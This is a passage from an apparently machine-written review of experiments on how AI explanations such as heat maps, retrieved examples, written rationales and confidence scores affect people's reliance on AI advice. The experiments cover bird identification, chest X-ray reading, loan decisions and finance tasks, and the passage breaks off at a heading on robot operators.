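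Better prediction did not lead to better reliance, probably because the two tasks require different knowledge. In the first part of the experiment, participants saw the AI's answer and had to decide whether it was right. To predict an answer, they could match the neighbours to the reference pictures. If both neighbours look like a particular species of sparrow, the AI has probably named that species, but the match is little help in judging whether the original bird belongs to it. Casolin and colleagues question whether the prediction test measures understanding, since people could work out what the AI would answer without knowing why.

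Neighbours that match a wrong answer can also look like evidence for it. In the first part, the neighbours disagreed with each other for only two birds, and the AI was right about one of those. So for four of its five errors, both neighbours came from the wrong species the AI named. This fits the false-confirmation hypothesis, because the same network made the error and retrieved the images that seemed to support it. Casolin and colleagues cite a similar result from *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), a bird-identification study with 136 participants. In that study, examples that matched the AI's wrong answer were especially likely to mislead people who knew about birds.

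### Examples that expose the AI's mistakes

Retrieved examples had the opposite effect in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2023). The 26 participants, most of whom had experience with machine learning, either judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. They worked through 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's answer. Half of the cases came with feature highlights or weights, and the other half came with the two nearest training cases. The AI was right on 62.5% of the cases.

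With examples, participants were right about 71% of the time on both tasks, which was better than they or the AI did alone. With highlights or weights, they were right 60.6% of the time on the income task and 64.4% on the biography task. The next table compares reliance in the two experiments. Its figures for Chen and colleagues combine both tasks and come from their published counts.

| Experiment and explanation | RAIR | RSR |
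|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, highlights or weights | 71% (25 of 35) | 42% (13 of 31) |
| Chen and colleagues, examples | 62% (26 of 42) | 63% (24 of 38) |
| Casolin and colleagues, highlights | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Casolin and colleagues, neighbours | 49.0% | 79.3% |

The levels of reliance in the two experiments are not comparable, partly because Chen and colleagues collected all the unaided answers before participants saw any AI advice, while participants in the bird experiment revised each answer immediately. But the direction of the effect can still be compared, and examples made people rely on the AI less than highlights did in one experiment and more in the other.

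The labels may explain why. Chen and colleagues showed the true answer for each example next to the AI's prediction, so participants could see when the AI had failed on similar cases. When the AI's new answer was wrong, participants who had started with the right answer kept it in 13 of 15 cases if the AI had also been wrong on both examples, and in 11 of 23 cases otherwise. Casolin and colleagues deliberately left labels out so that the examples would not carry more information than the highlights. This made the comparison fairer but removed what seems to have been the most useful part of the examples for catching errors. The counts are small and the tasks differ, so only an experiment that showed the same examples with and without labels could settle the question.

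Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which explanations helped them most. Eleven of the 26 participants preferred highlights or weights, but seven of those 11 performed better with examples. Some participants suggested highlighting keywords in the examples, a combination Chen and colleagues did not test.

### Do two visual aids cause overload?

Casolin and colleagues suggest that their combined display may have given people too much information because both aids were visual. They contrast their findings with those of Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022), who found in *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making* that charts worked better when combined with text or audio. In that experiment, 375 people rated the credibility of online claims. Text, speech and charts presented the same figures about how likely a claim was to be true and how many web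 articles supported it.

| Accompanying explanation | Accuracy without charts | Accuracy with charts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1% | 38.6% |
| Text | 47.2% | 49.6% |
| Audio | 55.6% | 55.3% |

Adding text or audio significantly improved on charts alone, but adding charts to text or audio made no significant difference. Most of the benefit therefore came from the text or audio, which, unlike the charts, also stated the system's verdict in words.

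Adding charts to the text raised accuracy by 2.4 points, while adding them to the audio lowered it by 0.3 points. These results do not support the idea that people struggle when both aids are visual. If they did, charts should have interfered more with text, which is also visual, than with speech.

The interaction contrasts are −2.1 points for charts with text and −4.8 for charts with audio, but neither fairly measures whether the explanations' effects are additive. The 34.1% group was the only one without an AI assessment. The calculation therefore subtracts the benefit of that assessment twice and adds it only once, which makes the contrast negative even if the explanations' effects are additive.

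The system that Robbemond and colleagues tested was also always right, so anything that made people agree with it improved their accuracy. The combined bird display would probably have looked helpful there too, since it produced the highest RAIR. Its disadvantage appeared only when the AI was wrong.

The bird results offer little evidence of overload. Casolin and colleagues report neither workload nor decision time. The combined group had the lowest final accuracy of the four groups, but it also had the lowest starting accuracy. It improved by 5.5 points, compared with 4.1 for highlights alone and 7.3 for neighbours alone. If the combined display had overwhelmed people, they should have improved less than with either aid alone.

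An experiment on the same collection of bird photographs suggests that two visual aids can work well together. In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022), some participants saw up to five neighbours, and others saw the same kind of display with added marks linking parts of the bird to matching parts of each neighbour. People who saw the marks were better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers than people who saw any other display in the study, including the neighbours without marks. The marks showed people which parts to compare, so they did not have to search for the connection themselves. This is the remedy recommended in research on the split-attention effect.

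Highlights can also make a wrong answer more convincing. In *Advancing Post-Hoc Case-Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting*, Kenny, Delaney and Keane (2023) asked 163 people to rate an AI's labels for everyday images. Each image appeared with a similar training image, and in half of the trials with wrong labels, boxes marked the matching parts. The boxes had no consistent effect overall, but in one set of images they raised the average rating of ambiguous errors from 2.83 to 3.04 out of 5. One such error was the label "lemon" for a pie decorated with lemons. Kenny and colleagues consider the higher rating reasonable because the picture contains lemons. The evidence is weak because they identified the ambiguous images after seeing the ratings and used a one-sided test.

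The amount of marking probably matters more than whether both aids are visual. In preliminary tests, Nguyen and colleagues found that nine or more links per neighbour made the display hard to interpret, while three gave people too little information, so they chose five.

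## Heat maps combined with written explanations in chest X-ray reading

On an X-ray, feature highlights are usually shown as a heat map, which marks the areas that mattered but does not describe what the AI system found there. A written explanation can name the finding and its location, but it may sound just as plausible when the verdict is wrong. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested each aid alone and both combined in a study of 85 doctors and medical students. They registered their study plan before collecting data.

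All participants had passed a short X-ray quiz. None was a qualified radiologist, though over a third were training to become one. Each read 80 X-rays in four sets of 20, with a different display for each set: the AI's verdict alone, or the verdict with a heat map, a written explanation or both. The verdict named one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants rated that finding "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present". In every set the AI was right on 14 X-rays and wrong on 6. Each image appeared equally often with each display, so no display had an easier set of images.

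Participants believed they were working with four different AI models, but the same image classifier produced every verdict. The heat maps came from Grad-CAM, a method that identifies which image regions raised the classifier's score for the suggested finding. The written explanations came from a language model trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Its input included the classifier's verdict and image features, so it produced a justification even when the verdict was wrong.

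Three experienced radiologists decided by majority vote whether each of the AI's verdicts was right. Agreement between each pair of radiologists was only 0.45 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the AI's "errors" are debatable. The AI never declared an X-ray clear, so all its errors were false alarms. The experiment therefore cannot show how explanations affect a reader when the AI misses a disease.

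### Accuracy with each display

Kayser's doctoral thesis, *Language as Interface to Medical Image Representation Learning* (2025), includes the study and gives the accuracy for each condition. The figures are estimates from a statistical model that allows for differences between participants and between images. The last row gives the interaction contrasts calculated from these estimates.

| Shown with the verdict | All cases | AI wrong | AI right | Seconds per case |
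|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.0% | 52.7% | 73.8% | 36.0 |
| Heat map | 65.4% | 53.1% | 71.4% | 39.6 |
| Written explanation | 65.5% | 46.4% | 74.5% | 42.8 |
| Both | 66.3% | 53.7% | 72.3% | 43.1 |
| Interaction contrast | +2.4 | +6.9 | +0.2 | −3.3 |

Overall accuracy hardly varied, and none of the differences was significant. Participants would have done better, at 70%, if they had agreed with every verdict. The displays mattered mainly when the AI was wrong. Participants then accepted 53.6% of its verdicts when they had only a written explanation and 46.3% when they also had a heat map.

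This 7.3-percentage-point reduction in over-reliance is the study's main result about combining the aids. It is significant at the 5% level but imprecise. Each condition includes 510 decisions about wrong verdicts (85 people with 6 cases each), and if those decisions are treated as independent, the true reduction could be from about 1 to 13 points. If the reduction is 7.3 points, a reader with both aids would catch one extra error for every 14 wrong verdicts.

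The evidence that written explanations caused the over-reliance is a little weaker. When the AI's verdict was wrong, accuracy was 6.3 points lower with text than with no explanation, a difference just short of statistical significance. The contrast of +6.9 is even less certain, with a rough range of −2 to +16. Unlike the super-additive result for film genres, it seems to have arisen because the heat map cancelled the harm done by the text. Participants with both aids caught only 1 point more of the AI's errors than those with neither.

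Adding the heat map may also make readers reject more correct verdicts, as acceptance of these fell from 74.5% to 72.3%. The drop was not significant, but it could matter because correct verdicts are more common than wrong ones. Based on these estimates, in 100 cases with 30 wrong verdicts, readers would catch about 2.2 more errors and reject about 1.5 more correct verdicts. If the AI were wrong less than about 23% of the time, the extra rejections would outnumber the extra catches. A hospital might still accept the extra rejections if false alarms led to harmful treatment.

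Participants' rankings of the displays differed from the study's results. On average, they ranked text alone first, text with heat maps a close second, no explanation third, and heat maps alone last. They also guessed that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text.

### Correct explanations for wrong verdicts

An explanation can be medically accurate even if the verdict is wrong. For example, an AI system might diagnose pneumonia and point to a pale patch in the right lung that is real and typical of pneumonia but has another cause. Kayser and colleagues therefore asked the three radiologists to rate the correctness of every explanation separately, on a seven-point scale. They rated how correctly the explanation supported the finding if the verdict was right, and how well it picked out image features that would be relevant to the suggested finding if the verdict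 was wrong.

This rating measures medical correctness, not faithfulness (how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning) or plausibility (how convincing people find it).

Kayser and colleagues then split the explanations of each type into a better-rated half and a worse-rated half. Since each verdict was either right or wrong, this gives four kinds of case.

| Kind of case | Verdict | Explanation | X-ray example |
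|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | Wrong | Worse-rated | The AI suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, because of streaky shadows at the base of the lungs. The poor explanations helped participants see the mistake. |
| Misleading | Wrong | Better-rated | The AI suggested bleeding into the air sacs. The text described patches near the centre of both lungs and listed bleeding as one of four possible causes. Explanations made participants more likely to agree. |
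| Confusing | Right | Worse-rated | The AI correctly suggested aspiration, which means that food or fluid has entered the lungs. The text favoured atelectasis and mentioned aspiration only as an alternative. Participants did worse than with no explanation. |
| Convincing | Right | Better-rated | The AI correctly suggested pneumonia in the lower right lung. Most participants agreed, especially those with a written explanation, although the text called atelectasis more likely. |

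The accuracies below show how much the quality of each explanation mattered.

| Kind of case | No explanation | Heat map | Written explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing | 54.4% | 59.4% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Misleading | 51.0% | 46.8% | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Confusing | 70.2% | 64.7% | 71.3% | 65.6% |
| Convincing | 77.3% | 78.2% | 78.7% | 82.5% |

When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 5 points higher with a bad heat map than with no explanation, so the heat map seems to have worked as a warning. With bad text, however, accuracy was 4.4 points lower than with no explanation. Accuracy was lowest, at 40.9%, when well-rated text accompanied a wrong verdict. Making explanations more medically accurate without improving the verdicts could therefore make some errors harder to catch.

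The comparison between columns is weakened because Kayser and colleagues split each explanation type at its own midpoint, so the same X-ray can count as misleading for the text but revealing for the heat map. For participants with no explanation, they sorted the images by the average rating of the three displays. The four percentages in a row therefore come from partly different images, and an interaction contrast calculated from them would mix the effect of the display with the difficulty of the X-rays. The earlier contrasts for right and wrong verdicts do not have this problem.

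The results for individual types of case are also fragile. When the AI's verdict was wrong, well-rated text explanations lowered accuracy by 10.1 points compared with no explanation, but the drop was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

### When both aids fail together

A second explanation is most useful when it reveals errors that the first does not. Suppose an AI system is wrong about 100 X-rays, and a reader rejects its verdict whenever either the heat map or the text looks faulty. Each looks faulty on 50 X-rays. If they are the same 50, the reader catches 50 errors, no more than with one explanation. If the faults occur independently, the reader catches about 75, and if they never overlap, all 100.

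For correct verdicts the effect is reversed, and the reader makes fewer mistakes when the aids' faults overlap. Suppose each aid looks faulty on 20 of 100 correct verdicts, and the reader rejects a verdict if either aid looks faulty. The reader wrongly rejects 20 verdicts if the faults coincide, 36 if they are independent and 40 if they never overlap. An ideal pair would therefore look faulty on different wrong verdicts but on the same correct ones. Aids that look reasonable in separate tests can make a good or a bad pair, depending on this overlap.

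Kayser and colleagues also had the radiologists rate the heat map and text as a joint explanation. When that rating matched the AI's verdict (a better-rated explanation for a right verdict, or a worse-rated one for a wrong verdict), participants with both aids were right 76.5% of the time, compared with 70.2% for no explanation, 72.0% for heat maps and 69.4% for text. The advantages over no explanation and text remained significant after correction. When the rating and the verdict did not match, participants with both aids were right 60.0% of the time, 3.9 percentage points below no explanation (p = 0.06).

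These figures probably overstate the benefit of the combination because the images differ between displays. Participants with both aids were 0.7 points less accurate overall than those with no explanation. If the matched and mismatched cases were equal halves of the same set of images, the gain of 6.3 points and the loss of 3.9 would average out to a gain of about 1 point instead.

A more direct test would compare the X-rays on which both aids were misleading with those on which only one was. Kayser and colleagues do not report that comparison. Both aids depended on the same image classifier, so they may have been faulty on the same X-rays more often than two independent aids would be.

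### Why the heat maps might have helped

Perhaps the heat map exposed a mismatch with the text. A reader who sees text about the left lung beside a heat map centred on the right one has a reason to doubt the verdict. Some participants did notice such conflicts, and one complained that the text and heat map sometimes pointed to opposite sides of the chest. Others saw heat maps that focused outside the lungs, which would be suspicious even without text.

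The statistical model gives this account some support. With heat maps, alone or combined with text, a higher correctness rating was associated with better accuracy on right verdicts and worse accuracy on wrong ones, so participants were responding to the quality of what they saw. This pattern was weaker and not significant for text alone. However, the coefficients for text alone and for both aids are 0.18 and 0.61, with standard errors large enough that the difference could be due to chance.

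Another result counts against the mismatch account. Participants who correctly rejected a verdict rated heat maps as more useful when the heat maps were less correct, as expected if bad heat maps revealed the error. Ratings of the two aids together showed no such trend. Because the radiologists did not rate how well the text and heat map agreed, nobody can check whether the benefit was concentrated on X-rays where they conflicted.

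The heat map is unlikely to have reduced over-reliance by slowing readers down and making them more careful. Text alone added 6.8 seconds per case compared with no explanation, yet over-reliance rose. Adding a heat map to the text took only another 0.3 seconds, and over-reliance fell. Participants may, however, have divided their time differently.

The heat map could also have lowered trust in general. Participants disliked heat maps and thought the model that used them was less accurate, so they may have agreed with it less. In that case, acceptance should fall for right and wrong verdicts alike. It fell by 7.3 points for wrong verdicts and 2.2 for right ones, which suggests that participants became more selective. But the difference is about 5 points, with a rough range of −2 to +12, so a general loss of trust could still explain the result. The high ranking of the combined display is mild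 evidence against that explanation.

Participants who had both aids probably did read the text, which counts against the simpler explanation that the heat map drew their attention away from it. Their averages were within 1 point of those for heat maps alone, whether the AI was right or wrong, as if the text had made no difference. But they took about as long as people who had only text, and they did better than people who had only heat maps when the joint explanation matched the verdict.

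The data therefore make extra reading time an unlikely explanation but cannot distinguish between the others. An experiment could distinguish between them by pairing some of the written explanations with heat maps from unrelated X-rays. These heat maps would contain no information about the case, so if they also reduced over-reliance by the same amount for right and wrong verdicts, the cause would be distrust or distraction.

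RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated for this study because Kayser and colleagues did not ask participants for an unaided answer first. They chose this design because they wanted participants to engage with the AI.

### Step-by-step reasoning from a newer model

The X-ray explanations were usually a single sentence from a fairly small model. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested longer explanations from GPT-4, a general-purpose language model. GPT-4 was more than a year old when they ran the experiment in late 2025. They recruited 101 radiologists in the United States, who were specialists, unlike Kayser and colleagues' participants. Each radiologist saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI scans for each of 20 patients, and typed in a diagnosis without a list of options.

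Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. One group worked without AI, one saw an AI diagnosis with little or no explanation, one saw a list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, and one saw a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The abstract writes this percentage-point difference as "12.2%".

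That figure combines the effect of the diagnosis with the effect of the explanation. The gain was 7.2 points (interval 0.3 to 14.2) compared with the group that saw a diagnosis and little else. This comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the explanation either, because asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also changed its diagnoses, which were right in 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct. It was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this left fewer cases and excluded those where the formats differed most.

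Spitzer and colleagues also reported separately how often radiologists followed wrong advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, the rates were:

- 30.6% with a diagnosis and little or no explanation
- 30.4% with step-by-step reasoning
- 80.0% with a list of five diagnoses, counting only agreement with the first one listed

Radiologists were about as good at rejecting wrong advice with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis. They were much better at it with step-by-step reasoning than with the list. These two explanations were similar in length (189 and 209 words on average), so the amount of text does not explain the difference. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes readers feel that it covers every possibility.

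These rates come from few cases. GPT-4 was wrong about only four patients in the step-by-step format, which gives 92 decisions from 23 radiologists, and it was not always wrong about the same patients in each format. No step-by-step case paired a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis. That misleading combination did the most damage in the X-ray study, so the later experiment cannot show whether longer reasoning would have prevented that damage. The radiologists also saw no heat maps, so the experiment does not show whether a heat map would still help readers who already have a detailed argument to check.

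## Specialists and non-specialists given the same explanations

The radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study and the non-specialists in Kayser and colleagues' study worked under conditions too different to show whether specialists need different explanations. In 2022, researchers based mainly at Johns Hopkins University ran a fairer test, published in 2024, that gave specialists and non-specialists the same cases and displays.

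The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, 132 of them radiologists and 88 working in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from "ChestAId", described to them as an AI tool that performed about as well as experts. In fact, radiologists had prepared the advice. For each participant, it was right on six X-rays and wrong on two.

One group of physicians saw boxes around the regions that supported the advice, a form of feature highlight. The other group saw a typical image of the suggested diagnosis for comparison, similar to a retrieved example. Everyone also saw a confidence score between 65% and 94%. The physicians examined each X-ray before the advice appeared but did not record an initial diagnosis, so RAIR and RSR cannot be calculated.

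### Marked regions and comparison images

| | Marked regions | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right | 92.8% (541 of 583) | 85.3% (617 of 723) |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong | 23.6% (45 of 191) | 26.1% (62 of 238) |
| Time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, marked regions multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis (the ratio of right answers to wrong ones) by about 2.4 compared with a comparison image, after adjusting for differences between participants. They also cut the time spent on the advice by about 17%. The advantage was largest for findings that are easy to overlook. With correct advice about a rib fracture, 64% of physicians who saw a marked region got the diagnosis right, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. The comparison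 image shows another patient's fracture, so the physician still has to find the one that a marked region would point out.

Wrong advice misled most physicians, whichever explanation they saw. The difference of 2.5 points between the explanations was not significant. If the decisions are treated as independent, the true difference could be anywhere from about 11 points in favour of the comparison image to 6 points in favour of marked regions. The experiment had no group without AI, so it did not measure how many of these X-rays the physicians would have read correctly alone.

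The researchers also measured "simple trust", or how quickly physicians aligned their diagnosis with the advice. Marked regions raised it among both radiologists and non-radiologists, and by nearly the same amount whether the advice was right (1.37 units) or wrong (1.32). The researchers interpret the higher simple trust as reliance without verification. If the marked regions had instead made the advice faster to check, physicians should have agreed quickly when it was right and rejected it quickly when it was wrong.

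### How radiologists differed from other physicians

When the advice was correct, how much marked regions helped depended on both the physician's specialty and the confidence score. The last column of the table converts each odds ratio into an accuracy, assuming for illustration that physicians would be right 85% of the time with a comparison image.

| Physicians | Confidence score | Odds ratio for marked regions | Adjusted p-value | Accuracy, if 85% with a comparison image |
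|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-radiologists | High (80–94%) | 5.1 | 0.002 | 97% |
| Non-radiologists | Low (65–79%) | 1.1 | 0.84 | 86% |
| Radiologists | High (80–94%) | 1.8 | 0.28 | 91% |
| Radiologists | Low (65–79%) | 3.1 | 0.03 | 95% |

Non-radiologists clearly benefited only when the score was high, and radiologists only when it was low. The researchers suggest that marked regions with high confidence especially influence non-radiologists, while radiologists are especially sceptical of comparison images with low confidence.

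However, the benefit is almost identical for the two groups when averaged over the two confidence levels, with an odds ratio of about 2.3. Every estimate in the table favours marked regions. So the three-way interaction, though statistically significant, is not a reason to show radiologists one type of explanation and other physicians the other, at least when the advice is right.

Radiologists seemed better at telling good advice from bad. On a scale from −4 to 4, they rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, compared with a gap of 0.39 points among non-radiologists. Ratings are weaker evidence than decisions, though. The study also had too few cases with wrong advice to test reliably whether the type of explanation affected how often physicians resisted it.

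### Confidence changed the explanations too

The researchers wanted ChestAId to resemble a realistic, high-performing system, so they made its explanations more specific when its confidence score was higher. High-confidence advice came with a tightly drawn box or a classic example of the disease, while low-confidence advice had a looser box or a subtler example.

The effect of the score therefore cannot be fully separated from the effect of the explanation's quality. Radiologists may have doubted a comparison image because the score beside it was 68%, or because the subtle example did not look much like the X-ray in front of them. A designer would need to know which, because changing how the screen displays confidence might help if the number caused the doubt, but the system needs better examples if the image caused it. An experiment could separate the two effects by showing precise and vague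 explanations at every confidence level.

The study also cannot show whether the aids' effects add up, because every participant saw a score and exactly one of the two explanation types.

### A combination designed for lay users

Szymanski, Millecamp and Verbert (2021), in *Visual, textual or hybrid*, tested visual and textual explanations of a model's predictions on lay users and experts. Lay users preferred the visual explanations but performed significantly worse with them. The researchers then combined the two types in a hybrid. Compared with the visual explanation, the hybrid significantly improved correct understanding, particularly among lay users, and was no harder to use. It helped experts less, as they had less trouble with the visual explanation.

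This is some of the most direct evidence that a combination can help one group more than another. But the combination's advantage over the visual explanation does not show that people need both parts. If the text supplied what lay users had missed, text alone might have worked just as well, as it nearly did in Robbemond and colleagues' experiment with charts. The result also concerns understanding, and in Papantonis and Belle's income experiment, people who understood the model better were no better at recognising its errors.

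"Expert" can also mean different things in this research. *Designing and Personalising Hybrid Multi-Modal Health Explanations for Lay Users*, a follow-up on health recommendations by Szymanski, Conati and colleagues, distinguishes AI experts, domain experts and lay users. A nurse may know what a health recommendation implies for a patient but not how to read a chart of feature weights, while a data scientist may have the opposite problem.

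### Need for cognition

People with the same knowledge may still differ in how willing they are to work through an explanation. Psychologists measure this with a questionnaire on need for cognition, a person's tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful thinking. Someone with a high score might be expected to benefit more from a detailed display.

Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions*, tested this idea with 288 online participants, who decided whether to approve eight loan applications. One group had no AI and another saw its verdict, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Four more groups saw all of that plus one kind of explanation:

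- three similar past applications
- weights for each attribute of the application
- a rule that the AI's verdict followed
- three counterfactuals, which are altered versions of the application that would have received the opposite verdict

Need for cognition did not significantly affect accuracy (p = 0.78) or how difficult participants found the decisions (p = 0.47). Participants with high and low scores also ranked the parts of the screen in the same order of importance, with the loan details first, the explanation second and the AI's verdict, confidence and accuracy last. Cau and Spano suggest that the task may have been so complex that the trait no longer mattered. They split participants at the median score, which puts people with nearly equal scores into opposite groups, but they found the same result when they used the full range of scores.

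The AI's confidence had a much clearer effect. High confidence made the odds that people followed the AI about 3.4 times as high and lowered the difficulty rating by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale. That could be dangerous, because the AI was right on only two of the four high-confidence loans and on three of the four low-confidence ones. Participants had been told it was 83% accurate, but it was right on five of the eight loans.

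No explanation type significantly improved accuracy overall under the study's strict threshold. From a later, exploratory analysis, Cau and Spano conclude that counterfactuals improved decisions in general but could confuse people when the AI was right. Their coefficients can be read more favourably. If wrong AI verdicts are the baseline in their model, as seems likely from the figures, counterfactuals raised the log-odds of a correct decision by 0.87 when the AI was wrong and by 0.03 (0.87 − 0.84) when it was right. Counterfactuals would then have helped people reject the AI's errors, with little effect on their accuracy when it was right. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature weights.

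*The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025) describes a second experiment, on screening job applicants. Participants could request explanations, and their group determined which of four kinds they received. The hybrid kind combined statistics about the training data with explanations of the model. It did not significantly improve accuracy or reduce over-reliance compared with the other kinds. Need for cognition again made no significant difference to either measure, although people with a higher need for cognition were more confident.

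### A reversal based on 133 decisions

A reanalysis of both experiments did find an effect of need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Cau and Spano (2025), in *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all*, compared feature weights with explanations of the model's more general rules. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, feature weights reduced over-reliance among people with a low need for cognition and increased it among people with a high need. The increase may have occurred because people who enjoy thinking hard used the details to justify the wrong verdict.

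If this result held up, it would be a strong argument for personalised displays, since the better explanation for one group would be the worse one for the other. But it rests on only 133 decisions and is barely significant (p = 0.041). The published figures are also hard to reconcile:

| Need for cognition | Explanation | Over-reliance given in the text | Over-reliance implied by the coefficients |
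|---|---|---|---|
| Low | General rules | 28% | 81% |
| Low | Feature weights | 11% | 62% |
| High | General rules | 17% | 67% |
| High | Feature weights | 24% | 80% |

The coefficients are for job screening, so the percentages in the text may be for the loan task, where people could have followed the AI less often. Cau and Spano do not explain the gap. The effect has the same direction in both columns, but an interface that sorted reviewers by personality would need much stronger evidence.

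The same reanalysis has a more reliable result for correct verdicts, based on 1,066 decisions. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.8 and feature weights multiplied them by 1.5, with no sign that either effect depended on the other (p = 0.73). The benefit of feature weights for these mostly inexperienced participants was therefore about the same at both confidence levels, unlike the benefit of marked regions for non-radiologists in the ChestAId experiment.

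### Withholding advice from people who feel expert

Another way to adapt a display is to show less. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested an AI adviser that sometimes abstained from giving advice. The analysis covered 455 people, who each made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. One group received advice every time. The other saw the message "No advice available" on two decisions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

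The 115 participants who rated their own financial skill most highly counted as experts, whether or not they had any professional experience.

| Participants | Outcome | Advice every time | Advice sometimes withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | Mental burden (1–5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Self-rated experts | Advice accepted | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | Mental burden (1–5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |
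| Everyone else | Advice accepted | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI withheld some of its advice, self-rated experts reported about 20% less burden and were more willing to accept the advice they did get. Withholding advice seems mainly to have prevented a decline in acceptance. Among experts who started with a wrong answer, acceptance fell from 56.7% to 41.4% over the session when the AI always gave advice, and rose slightly, from 60.6% to 67.2%, when it sometimes withheld advice. Among non-experts, burden did not change, and the fall in acceptance was not significant.

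Wolczynski and colleagues conclude that experts accepted more advice because their burden was lighter. By their own estimate, however, the lighter burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the roughly 15-point increase. Participants also rated their burden after making all their decisions, so those who had found the advice agreeable may have remembered the task as easier.

The comparison group also received advice on two decisions where the other group got none. Each of these decisions had two good options, and when a participant chose one, the AI recommended the other. This advice was sound, but it contradicted people who had already chosen well, which may explain some of the extra burden. Experts who encountered more disagreement were no less likely to accept later advice, but the disagreement could still have added to their burden.

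The AI's advice was always right, so accepting it more often could not do harm. With an AI that sometimes makes mistakes, the same change might increase over-reliance. The experiment also varied how often people received advice rather than which explanations came with it, so it supports removing whole recommendations more directly than removing explanation panels.

### Four traits that studies often merge

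Researchers have used the word "expert" for radiologists, people who know about machine learning, and people who feel good about their finances. A display that suits one of these groups may not suit another, so it helps to distinguish the traits that define them.

| Trait | How a study can measure it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Domain expertise | Profession, specialty or years of practice | Radiologists and non-radiologists benefited from marked regions at different confidence levels |
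| Skill at the review task | Accuracy of unaided decisions | Similar bird images mainly affected people who were already accurate, though the evidence was weak |
| Familiarity with AI | Training or a test of AI knowledge | Mostly a background variable in these experiments |
| Thinking style | A need-for-cognition questionnaire | No effect on accuracy in two experiments, and a fragile reversal in the reanalysis |

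The ChestAId experiment does not separate the first two traits. An emergency physician may know as much about pneumonia as a radiologist but have read far fewer X-rays, so the difference between the groups could come from practice at reading images. Specialty was also a rough measure of skill, because 166 of the 220 physicians were still residents. The researchers adjusted for job title, years in practice and knowledge of AI. These adjustments reduce the problem but do not show how each trait changes the effect of an explanation.

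Traits can also overlap by accident. In the loan experiment, people with a high need for cognition reported more experience with loan approval (1.97 out of 5, compared with 1.69). If they had made better decisions, either their need for cognition or their experience could have been the reason.

Wolczynski and colleagues found that people's self-rated skill predicted how they responded to abstention, but the accuracy of their first answers did not. A system that offered less advice to everyone who felt expert would therefore also offer less to people who were confident but often wrong.

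### Should different reviewers get different displays?

A difference between specialists and non-specialists justifies separate displays only if each group does best with a different display. In the ChestAId experiment, the best display did not differ, because marked regions did at least as well as comparison images for both groups when the advice was right. The 2021 hybrid helped lay users most, but that justifies withholding it from experts only if it slows them down or makes their decisions worse. The expertise reversal effect makes this plausible, but none of these experiments demonstrates it for a combination of AI explanations.

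The evidence is too weak to justify choosing a display based on a reviewer's need-for-cognition score. The evidence for letting confident reviewers work without constant advice is stronger, but it comes from lay people using an AI that never made mistakes, and selecting those reviewers by self-rated skill would be risky. Choosing a display based on reviewers' preferences would be no safer, because lay users preferred the visual explanations they did worse with.

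For now, designers can sensibly start with one display for everyone and optional help for interpreting it. Before creating separate versions for specialists and non-specialists, they should test the same combinations of explanations on both groups, with enough wrong AI verdicts to measure over-reliance in each. Separate versions would also need regular review because people's needs can change with practice, as fact-checkers' needs may.

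## Workload when layers of explanation are added

Everything on a review screen takes up some of the reviewer's limited attention, whether or not the reviewer is a specialist. Researchers who study people supervising robots have tested how much attention this takes by adding information to a display in layers. Many of them follow a three-level model from the US Army Research Laboratory. The first level shows what the software agent in charge of the robots plans to do, the second shows why, and the third shows what it expects to happen and how uncertain it is. The plan alone is much like a verdict without an explanation, the reasoning is like a written explanation, and the uncertainty is like a confidence score. These researchers call the amount of information displayed "transparency".

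### Robot operators and the extra layer

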